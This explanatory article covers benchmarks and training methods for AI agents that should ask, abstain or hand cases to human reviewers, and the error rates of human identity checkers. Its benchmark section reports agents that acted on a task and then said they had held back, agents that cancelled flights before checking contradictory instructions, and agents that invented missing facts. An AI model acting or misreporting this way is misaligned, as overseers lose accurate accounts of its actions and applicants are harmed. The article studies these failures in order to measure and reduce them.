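Most of the gaps appear only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could read the SQL requests and inspect the databases, but 11 per cent when it could read only the requests. The newcomer's certificate may likewise look routine until the agent tries to fill in the date box.

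The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap.
- Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent's questions resolve.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps. If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them each resolve a gap, its precision is 8 per cent and its recall is 80 per cent. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its precision, recall and Ask-F1 would all be 80 per cent. An agent that asks one question that resolves a gap, then guesses the rest, has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 20 per cent, and an Ask-F1 of 33 per cent.

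The next table compares how many tasks each model solved, in at least one of three tries, when it had all the information and when it had to ask.

| Model and domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
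| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks exaggerates how bad the agents were at asking. A task needs every gap filled, so an agent that asks about three of four gaps fails just like one that asks about none. Recall, the share of gaps an agent finds, is the fairer measure, but no model found more than about 36 per cent of the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so many common engineering practices that they make a confident best guess instead. A program that turns 1968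 into 1 January 1968 makes a similar guess.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column despite having a note saying that the column did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, rewarding questions that addressed a gap in the task and penalising those that didn't. The model's precision, recall and share of tasks solved all rose. Training only on SQL tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect doubt it can't resolve. That may be right, but each domain had only 30 test tasks, both domains used the same tool, and every task contained gaps,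 so the model may partly have learned that asking questions is rewarded in this test.

Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0. The leaderboard does not label this score, but it is probably the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24 in the paper, so scores from the two sources aren't directly comparable. On the leaderboard, the best model scored about twice as high as Opus 4.6.

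An applicant usually gets one try, but the score counts a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard and the tries independent, a score of 80 would mean that about 42 per cent of single tries succeed, since 1 − 0.58³ is about 0.80. The true figure is probably higher, because a model will solve some tasks every time.

### Seeing a problem and carrying on

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the test can't show whether an agent asks needless questions when nothing is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing tasks. The agent should go ahead in one version, while the other changes a single detail so that the agent should stop and either refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

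Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5 per cent of the 263 pairs right, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. On average, the models went ahead correctly in 81 per cent of cases and held back correctly in 59 per cent. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67 per cent of pairs) and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted (28 per cent). In one task with conflicting evidence, a file's properties dated it to 2024 while a registry listed it as 2025, which is similar to a certificate and a passport disagreeing.

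Liu and colleagues also found that in 74 per cent of failures where the problem came to light during the work, the agent had seen it in a tool's output and carried on. Better detection would not have prevented these failures. The models were not noticeably more careful when a task involved making a change, such as sending money or deleting a file, than when it only called for a report.

Several models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then said it had not. An administrative agent could similarly send the newcomer a refusal and then note in her file that it had referred the case.

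If agents tend to carry on, an office could have a separate program force the handover. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) passed a step from a small model to a large one when the small model's word probabilities showed enough uncertainty about its next action. In simulated household tasks, a small Qwen model succeeded 68 per cent of the time alone and 81 per cent with GPT-5.2's help on the uncertain steps. Handing over steps at random, at a rate meant to give the same number of handovers, reached 77 per cent, so most of the gain came from having help at all. For an unlisted registry, a simple list lookup can trigger the handover without measuring the model's uncertainty.

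### Benefit claims with a fact missing

The test closest to an administrative office's work comes from Stanford and uses training material from Colorado's labour department. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote unemployment claims that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible or missing a fact that the law requires. In one claim, a worker quit after the employer cut hourly pay from $35 to $25. The worker qualifies only if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it, but the file doesn't mention an objection.

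Four leading AI platforms had access to the statutes and official guidance, but when a claim was missing a fact, they correctly withheld a decision only 15 per cent of the time on average. Otherwise, they ruled yes or no. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to wait when information is missing, raised that figure but also made the systems withhold decisions on clear claims.

The researchers got better results, with 89 per cent accuracy overall, by making the system list every legal requirement, check each one against the facts and name what is missing before it decides anything. This method should suit a city office well, because a reviewer can see what to find out from "issuer confirmed: no evidence" but not from "confidence: 62 per cent". But it can only check requirements that somebody has written down. If the city's guidance doesn't say that a registry needs confirming,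 the agent will mark every listed requirement as met and decide without confirming the registry.

An agent can also reach the correct decision without following the correct procedure. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields and checked whether the agents gave the required notices and obtained consent. In government benefits, 118 of 140 runs reached the right result, but only 6 of those also followed the required process. An AI judge made many of these assessments, and it agreed with an expert on 88 per cent of a development sample, so the exact figure is uncertain. The test doesn't measure escalation, but it does suggest that an office should check what its agent told the newcomer about the referral as well as whether it made one.

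*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment at Alibaba, which in August 2024 randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats. When software handed over a chat because the agent couldn't solve the problem, the workers maintained the quality of service. They were less successful when the handover came after the customer had become frustrated, partly because they then sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Supervisors who stepped in earlier on their own judgment limited the damage. The company didn't randomise the moment of handover, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems. Still, it seems wise to refer the newcomer after her first failed upload instead of her fifth.

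### How closely the tasks resemble document checks

The loan test resembles office work in that the agent reads a form and says yes or no, but it counts the lender's decision as the right answer, whereas whether a registrar issued the newcomer's certificate is a matter of fact. The loan forms also all fit the model's input, so the test doesn't measure how agents handle documents they can't parse.

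The SQL tasks are closer in one respect. A database has fixed columns, and an agent that maps "overcrowded" to the nearest column makes the same kind of mistake as an agent that puts the newcomer's registry under its neighbour. Software repair is the least similar, but it shows how readily a model fills a gap with a familiar default.

In both halves of HiL-Bench, the simulated colleague can fill every planted gap, but a real reviewer may never have heard of the newcomer's registry. The tests also include no forgers, who would try to make a document look routine so that the agent doesn't refer it to a reviewer. An agent that does well on the tests has shown that it can notice a gap that nobody is trying to hide and ask a well-informed person about it, which is probably easier than handling foreign certificates.

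### What to measure before deployment

An office could adapt the paired design to its own files. Two versions of a file would contain the same certificate, except that one would name a listed registry and the other an unlisted one. Another pair would differ only in whether the birth date is complete. Testers should include plenty of ordinary documents, because even a small rate of needless referrals can fill the reviewers' queue.

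Suppose an office receives 10,000 documents a year, 300 of them from unlisted registries. The agent refers 75 per cent of those 300 to reviewers, and needlessly refers 5 per cent of the rest. Reviewers then receive 225 cases that need them and 485 that don't, while the agent decides the other 75 documents from unlisted registries on its own.

The office should also measure the agent's thresholds for accepting and rejecting separately. It can submit the same certificate several times, each time with a different statement of how many such certificates turn out to be genuine. Each time, the agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, based on the office's own estimates of the losses. The office should also submit the certificate once without the statement, to see whether the agent makes up a number.

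For each referral, testers need to record whether the agent named the actual gap, how many irrelevant questions it asked, and how many times the applicant had to try before a person took over. They should take the agent's actions from the system's log, not the agent's own summary, since some agents act first and later claim they held back. Testers should run each file several times and give credit only if the agent gets it right every time. The office has to repeat the test whenever it changes models, because the escalation threshold differed by 38 points even within the GPT-5 family.

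## Training a model to abstain

An office whose agent refers too few cases can switch to another model or train the one it has. The training has to overcome a tendency to guess that the model probably learned in earlier training, because most tests of language models give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If an error also scores zero, a guess never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right.

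OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a version for general readers, uses the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it admits it doesn't know. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. An agent that invents a day and month for the newcomer makes the same mistake, though in her case nobody knows the right answer.

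Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If only right answers earn a point, training makes lucky guesses more likely and abstentions less likely.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

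p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is above τ, as in Chow's rule. With τ at 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose 0.05 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 90 per cent, it would gain 0.05 on average, so it should answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose an equivalent penalty and want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, an unstated threshold can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one looks better.

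### More reasoning, less abstaining

In 2025, the training that made models better at mathematics seemed to make them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that the models should have declined to answer definitively. Some of these had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* created the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

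Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one collection and on almost none in another, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

In the best-known finding, reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 per cent in two models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, compared with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. When s1.1 had more time to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Standing instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

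Kirichenko and colleagues also tracked another model, Tülu 3, during training. It abstained far less often on questions with missing context after the first stage, when it learned from example conversations. They suspect that few of those examples lacked context. If so, a model trained on thousands of completed forms may also have learned to fill in the newcomer's form when information is missing.

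That test included GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date, but tests of newer models found similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 images, each with an instruction for a robot. The models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the picture, and 2.6 per cent of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object. More reasoning again reduced abstention, this time in GPT 5.4.

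*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that open reasoning models tended to do worse on questions they should decline, and that they reasoned at least as long on those questions as on answerable ones. Neither test covers the models that led the HiL-Bench leaderboard in December 2026, so the problem may have shrunk since.

Like the agents in AgentAbstain, reasoning models often carry on despite their doubts. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models while they worked on unanswerable mathematics problems. When interrupted, a model could often explain why the problem had no answer, even if it later invented one. The researchers then monitored the model's activations for signs that it had recognised the problem as unanswerable, and encouraged it to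 abstain when they found them. With this method, Qwen3-14B abstained on 78 per cent of the unanswerable problems, up from 54, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.5 points.

### Three earlier training methods

R-Tuning tests a model on a set of questions, then fine-tunes it to express uncertainty about the ones it seems not to know. The training labels reflect what the model knew when tested, so they can go out of date as training continues.

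TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under this reward, answering scores higher on average than abstaining if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

In RLCR, the model states its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that number and the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.8² = −0.64. Users can then set a threshold on the stated confidence. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Its confidence scores generally kept improving, but its accuracy on competition mathematics peaked early and then declined.

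### Rewarding a safe fallback

Arora and colleagues published another method, GracefulRL, in October 2026. Success earns a reward of 1, an error earns 0, and a fallback earns c, a number between 0 and 1. The fallback might be to say "I don't know", undo some changes or hand the task to another model. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so the model should attempt a task only when p is above c. If you subtract c from all three rewards, you get Terven and colleagues' rule with τ equal to c.

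With this reward, a standard policy-gradient method can train the model to stop attempting the task before it has learned to do it well. Such methods make responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts and c is 0.4. A fallback then earns twice as much as the average attempt, so training makes fallbacks more common. Once 999 in 1,000 responses are fallbacks, a batch of 32 will usually contain nothing else. All 32 then earn 0.4, none is above average, and the model stops changing. It might have learned to succeed 70 per cent of the time if it had kept attempting the task.

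*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a similar collapse mathematically. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the model, shrinks towards zero as one outcome takes over. They also saw the collapse in a maze where a small network could either look for the goal or walk to an easily reached safe square. With the standard method, the network soon chose the safe square every time if the reward for doing so was 0.3 or more. At 0.2 it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square.

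GracefulRL replaces the average reward with an objective that has two logarithms:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding an error, whether by succeeding or by falling back. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so a model with almost no chance of success scores very badly. The table compares two models on the same task, using natural logarithms and c = 0.4.

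| | Success | Fallback | Error | Average reward | Two-logarithm objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still trying | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.400 | −1.11 |
| Almost given up | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.406 | −2.76 |

The average reward slightly favours the model that has almost given up, while the new objective strongly favours the one that is still trying.

GracefulRL gives rare successes much more weight in training than the original reward does. Suppose a batch of 32 tries contains 1 success, 29 fallbacks and 2 errors. Under the original reward, a success counts 2.5 times as much as a fallback. Under GracefulRL, with the settings from the language-model experiments and c at 0.4, each fallback gets a weight of 0.4/31, or about 0.013. The success gets that plus 0.6/2, or about 0.313 in total, which is about 24 times as much as a fallback. The extra weight falls as successes become more common.

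Giving successes extra weight has no effect if a batch contains none. In the maze, with a fallback reward of 0.8, GracefulRL still collapsed with 16 or 32 tries per batch, but not with 64.

### What the cautious model got wrong

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics problems with five levels of caution, each with its own value of c and sentence in the prompt. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model made errors on 79.1 per cent of tries at the least cautious level. At the most cautious level, with c at 0.8, it made errors on 8.9 per cent, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

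That is a very good tradeoff, but many of the remaining answers were still wrong. The bold setting had 79.1 per cent errors, so it succeeded at most 20.9 per cent of the time, which means the cautious setting succeeded at most 17.8 per cent of the time. The cautious setting therefore answered at most 26.7 per cent of the problems and got at least a third of those wrong, even though the model should have answered only when it was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

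The logarithms may be partly responsible. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with a fixed probability p below c. The model then maximises its average reward by always falling back, but maximises the two-logarithm objective by attempting the task with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, it would attempt the task 22 per cent of the time and be wrong in nine out of ten attempts. These attempts give the model practice during training, but an office wouldn't want its agent to issue verdicts on cases it should have referred.

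GracefulRL also worked in Minesweeper, which has several steps and so is closer to an office procedure. The player opens squares one at a time, and opening a mine ends the game. A model that earned points only for finished boards won 67.4 per cent of its games and hit a mine in 17 per cent. Another copy, trained using GracefulRL with a fallback reward of 0.5, won 77.4 per cent and hit a mine in 6 per cent. The ordinary model made many of its mistakes late in the game, when it had little to lose by gambling. An agent that earns credit only for completed files has a similar reason to guess on the last empty field.

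### Training a separate checker

Terven and colleagues also trained a selector, a separate component that decides whether to show each answer, and left the answering model unchanged. Qwen3-14B wrote four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The researchers marked all 8,000 answers as right or wrong and trained the selector to predict the mark from the question and the answer. They then calibrated its predictions on another 500 questions. At test time, the system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above the threshold.

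The baseline method was to ask the original model whether its answer was true and calibrate that response in the same way. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent. Per 1,000 questions, the selector gave 309 answers, 107 more than the baseline, and about 45 of them were wrong, compared with about 46 of the baseline's.

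The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B itself to answer or abstain, testing four variants with three runs each. Changing the training recipe helped in some runs and hurt in others. Each run used only 504 questions, so these results don't rule out the approach.

Terven and colleagues point to one possible obstacle. If the model answers a question on all eight tries, raising the threshold τ lowers every score by the same amount. Training compares each try's score with the average of the others, so the reduction cancels out. The threshold therefore directly affects training only if the model already abstains on some of its tries.

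*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more support for a separate checker. The researchers trained three models only to answer correctly, then used a probe of each model's activations to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the error rate was on average 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The probe did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 cases.

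TruthRL outperformed the original model with a good checker because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was better at choosing which ones to decline. About 84 per cent of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, almost the same share as for the best separate checker.

Abstention training also makes the level of caution hard to change afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. GracefulRL lets the office set the level of caution in the prompt, but only to levels the developer trained.

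A city office could train a checker on its own archive. But because the office seldom rechecks its refusals, the checker might learn to predict the office's past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

### Unfamiliar questions

The newcomer needs an agent that abstains when given a kind of document it never saw in training. Whether abstention training transfers to new kinds of input is the least established part of this research.

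Terven and colleagues tested their selector on NQ-Open, another collection of short factual questions in English, without recalibrating it. If its estimates were right, the error rate would be below 35 per cent at a 65 per cent threshold and below 15 per cent at an 85 per cent threshold.

| Threshold | Highest expected error rate | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
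| 85% | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

The selector stayed well within both limits on TriviaQA but exceeded both on NQ-Open. Its average score on NQ-Open was −0.012, better than the baseline's −0.031 but worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining. Some answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. After the researchers corrected the grading of a sample by hand, the score rose to −0.004, which may not differ from zero.

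NQ-Open and TriviaQA both consist of short English questions with known answers. They are probably much more alike than a German identity card and a certificate from an unlisted registry, perhaps in another script.

Arora and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested the model they had trained on mathematics with a sample of AbstentionBench questions, which cover subjects such as history and medicine. Its F1 score for abstentions, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary chat model from the same family scored 0.590.

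The researchers describe this as "hints of generalization", which seems about right. In their sample, 44.7 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, 44.7 per cent precision and an F1 score of about 0.62. The comparison is rough because they report an average over the 20 collections, but part of the gain may come from abstaining more. However, the benchmark counts abstaining on an answerable but too hard question as a mistake, although GracefulRL trained the model to do this.

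That difference matters for the newcomer because her certificate raises both kinds of question. The registry either issued it or didn't, but the agent doesn't know which, and nobody can say what day she was born. A model that has learned to abstain on hard mathematics may not recognise either kind of question here, since her certificate doesn't look hard to read.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports some transfer to subjects outside the training data, using a 3-billion-parameter model trained to decline a question and then explain what was wrong with it. Such explanations would be useful to an office because a reviewer could act on one like "the certificate gives no day of birth". But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, abstention learned by fine-tuning on examples did not carry over well to new subjects, and further fine-tuning could weaken it. An office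 that trains its agent to abstain and later fine-tunes it to read a new form should therefore test abstention again.

None of these studies used identity documents or included forgers. An office could adapt the deletion method from AbstentionBench by removing the day and month from complete certificates and rewarding the agent for reporting that they are missing. To test whether the agent can handle unfamiliar cases, the office would have to hold out some registries and some types of gap from the training set, because training on incomplete dates might not help the agent handle single names.

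### Abstaining too often

Training can also make a model abstain when it should answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models may end up too cautious or too bold. Needless abstention delays applicants, because a document that the agent could have accepted in seconds goes into a queue.

The risk of abstaining unnecessarily seems to grow when the input changes. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a probe that learned when to abstain from one collection of questions. On a different collection, it abstained on 26.9 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Training it on two collections, with the same total number of examples, reduced that to 9.9 per cent. An office with room for 2,000 training documents should therefore probably draw them from many registries rather than a few.

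A low error rate can hide needless abstention. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right with one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05 per cent of all questions and the second to 8 per cent, so a vendor could advertise the first as 160 times more reliable, even though it leaves 95 per cent of questions unanswered. The second might do just as well if it answered only the 5 per cent it was surest of, so the office should compare error rates when both models answer the same share of questions.

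The office described earlier receives 10,000 documents a year, 300 of them from unlisted registries. Its agent refers 225 of those 300 and needlessly refers 5 per cent of the other 9,700, which gives reviewers 710 cases a year. They can handle 1,000. If training raised the 225 to 285 but also raised needless referrals to 12 per cent, reviewers would receive 1,449 cases a year. After one year, 449 would still be waiting, and someone who applied then would wait more than five months.

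As intended, the training gets 60 more people with unfamiliar documents a human decision. But all 285 of them now wait behind 1,164 people who didn't need a reviewer. Preventing this requires a training set with plenty of documents that look odd but that the agent can handle, such as a faded certificate from a listed registry, and a penalty when the agent refers them.

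## What human reviewers add

Waiting for a reviewer helps the newcomer only if the reviewer judges her certificate more accurately than the agent would have, gets to it before the delay does too much harm, and can register her even though her details don't fit the form. The earlier calculation of when to escalate assumed that reviewers are never wrong, but tests of professional identity checkers suggest that they are wrong quite often.

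### Passport officers and faces

Most of these tests involve comparing faces. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test run at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. Students went from desk to desk as applicants, and officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a laptop photo of either that student or a lookalike. The 30 officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photos and accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent ones. Real impostors are probably harder to catch, because the photos in the test were only a few days old and the researchers chose the lookalikes from a small group.

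Older photos caused more wrongful rejections. In a later test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photos with ones that were two years old or from official ID. Together, they correctly accepted 71 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 89 per cent of those that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall.

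Years of service made no difference to accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. But some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70 per cent on tasks where guessing would give 50.

Passport officers also check lists of possible matches produced by face recognition software. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who did this about 60 times a day made mistakes on about half the lists and were no better than untrained students.

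*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether specialists could spot morphed photos, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. In one test, 469 specialists, mostly government employees from more than 40 countries, compared each photo with a trusted picture taken at a border gate and decided whether the photo was genuine or morphed. In another test, 410 specialists had to decide without the trusted picture.

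| Line of work | Accuracy with a trusted picture | Accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Case handlers (passports, visas, ID) | 63% | 57% |
| Document examiners, first line | 61% | 58% |
| Document examiners, second line | 69% | 63% |
| Document examiners, third line | 66% | 62% |
| Face comparison experts | 73% | 65% |
| All specialists | 64% | 59% |
| Students | 57% | not tested |

The case handlers do the job closest to a city reviewer's. Of the 150 who had a trusted picture, 11 scored above 90 per cent, but about a quarter scored below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Longer training made no significant difference in this test. The four automated detectors that Godage and colleagues tried were more accurate than the average specialist. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes research that found combining software with human judgments worked better than using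 either alone.

The newcomer's certificate has no photo, and none of these studies measured whether reviewers can distinguish genuine certificates from forgeries when the registry is unfamiliar. A reviewer who has never seen such a certificate may be no better than the agent at judging its appearance. The reviewer's advantage is more likely to come from making inquiries.

### What the Home Office tells non-specialists

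Reviewers in a city office may have no specialist training. Britain's Home Office publishes a guide to spotting basic forgeries, written by its National Document Fraud Unit. The guide's web page, *Examining identity documents* (2014), lists a new edition dated 21 October 2026. The previous edition, *Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, is from July 2025.

In the 2025 edition, the unit tells readers to check whether the document gives the person the right to live and work in the country, whether the person matches the photo, and whether the document is genuine. A magnifying glass shows whether the background consists of solid lines or the dots of a home printer, and a torch behind the page shows the watermark. Under ultraviolet light, security paper should look dull, while ordinary paper shines. The unit also tells readers to tilt the document to see whether inks and holograms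 change, feel for raised print, and look for damage around the photo and the date of birth.

Much of this requires the original document, not an uploaded image. The unit also advises comparing faces feature by feature. Nearly all the Sydney officers had learned a similar method, and they did no better than students.

The guide is a poor fit for the newcomer's certificate. It covers passports, residence permits, driving licences and similar cards, many of which have security features that a district registry may never have used. It tells readers to identify a fantasy document by checking whether it appears on PRADO or a similar site, EDISON, but a genuine birth certificate might not appear there either. The only contacts the guide gives are the police and immigration enforcement, for documents the reader suspects are false. A reviewer who merely doesn't recognise a document needs someone else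 to ask, such as a consulate or a colleague who knows the country.

### The example with fallible reviewers

The cost of escalating has to include the reviewer's mistakes. Let r be the share of genuine documents that reviewers refuse and a the share of forgeries they pass. With the same symbols as before, the expected cost of escalating is

E + p × r × R + (1 − p) × a × A.

Suppose reviewers refuse 10 per cent of genuine documents and pass 20 per cent of forgeries. For a certificate that is 95 per cent likely to be genuine, escalating costs 40 for the referral, 0.95 × 0.10 × 400 = 38 for wrongful refusals and 0.05 × 0.20 × 2,000 = 20 for accepted forgeries. The total is 98, compared with 100 for accepting the certificate without review. Escalation is still slightly better, but reviewers' errors reduce its advantage from 60 to 2. If a referral costs 60 instead of 40, escalating costs 118 and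 the agent should accept the certificate.

The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates, keeping the cost of a referral at 40. Two rows use rates from the Sydney face tests. These give a rough idea of how much human error can matter, but they don't measure how well people judge certificates.

| Reviewer | Genuine refused | Forgeries passed | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
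| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| As accurate as officers facing a live applicant | 6% | 14% | 77 |
| In the example | 10% | 20% | 98 |
| As accurate as officers and students with older photos | 29% | 11% | 161 |

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the range of p in which escalation is the best choice. With the reviewers in the example, it shrinks from 0.10–0.98 to about 0.58–0.95. If a certificate is only 50 per cent likely to be genuine, escalating it now costs more than rejecting it (260 against 200), because reviewers would let through too many forgeries.

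A reviewer who asks the registry does better than one who only looks at the paper. At the rates assumed earlier, registries confirm 90 per cent of genuine certificates and 2 per cent of forged ones. Accepting only confirmed certificates would bring the cost down to 80, provided the inquiry didn't add to the cost of the referral. The cost could fall further if the reviewer asked applicants without a confirmed entry for other evidence instead of refusing them.

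An office can measure its reviewers' error rates by adding certificates whose status it already knows to their queue. Telling reviewers the results would also give them the feedback that the Sydney officers lacked. The large differences between individuals suggest that choosing reviewers by their test scores would help more than choosing them by seniority.

### Do reviewers follow the machine?

Reviewers may also defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Its strength seems to depend on who is deciding and what they have at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though it lists one of the nine twice. Several of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had little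 reason to examine the advice carefully. When experts did tasks like those they do at work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers similar evidence. On an identification task, members of the public had an 18 per cent predicted chance of following a wrong AI recommendation, compared with 8 per cent for cadets at West Point, the American military academy.

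In public administration research, *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no automation bias. This is fairly reassuring, though the experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants didn't trust the algorithm more than the expert, but they may have trusted both too much.

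The Dutch researchers also examined whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. This tendency could harm a foreign applicant whose papers the agent has questioned. One experiment found the effect, but the one with civil servants did not. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because their experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

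*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which American child protection workers saw an algorithm's risk predictions while deciding which reports to investigate. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would also do better than the algorithm alone. The workers had other information about the families, much as a reviewer who has talked to the newcomer knows more than the agent.

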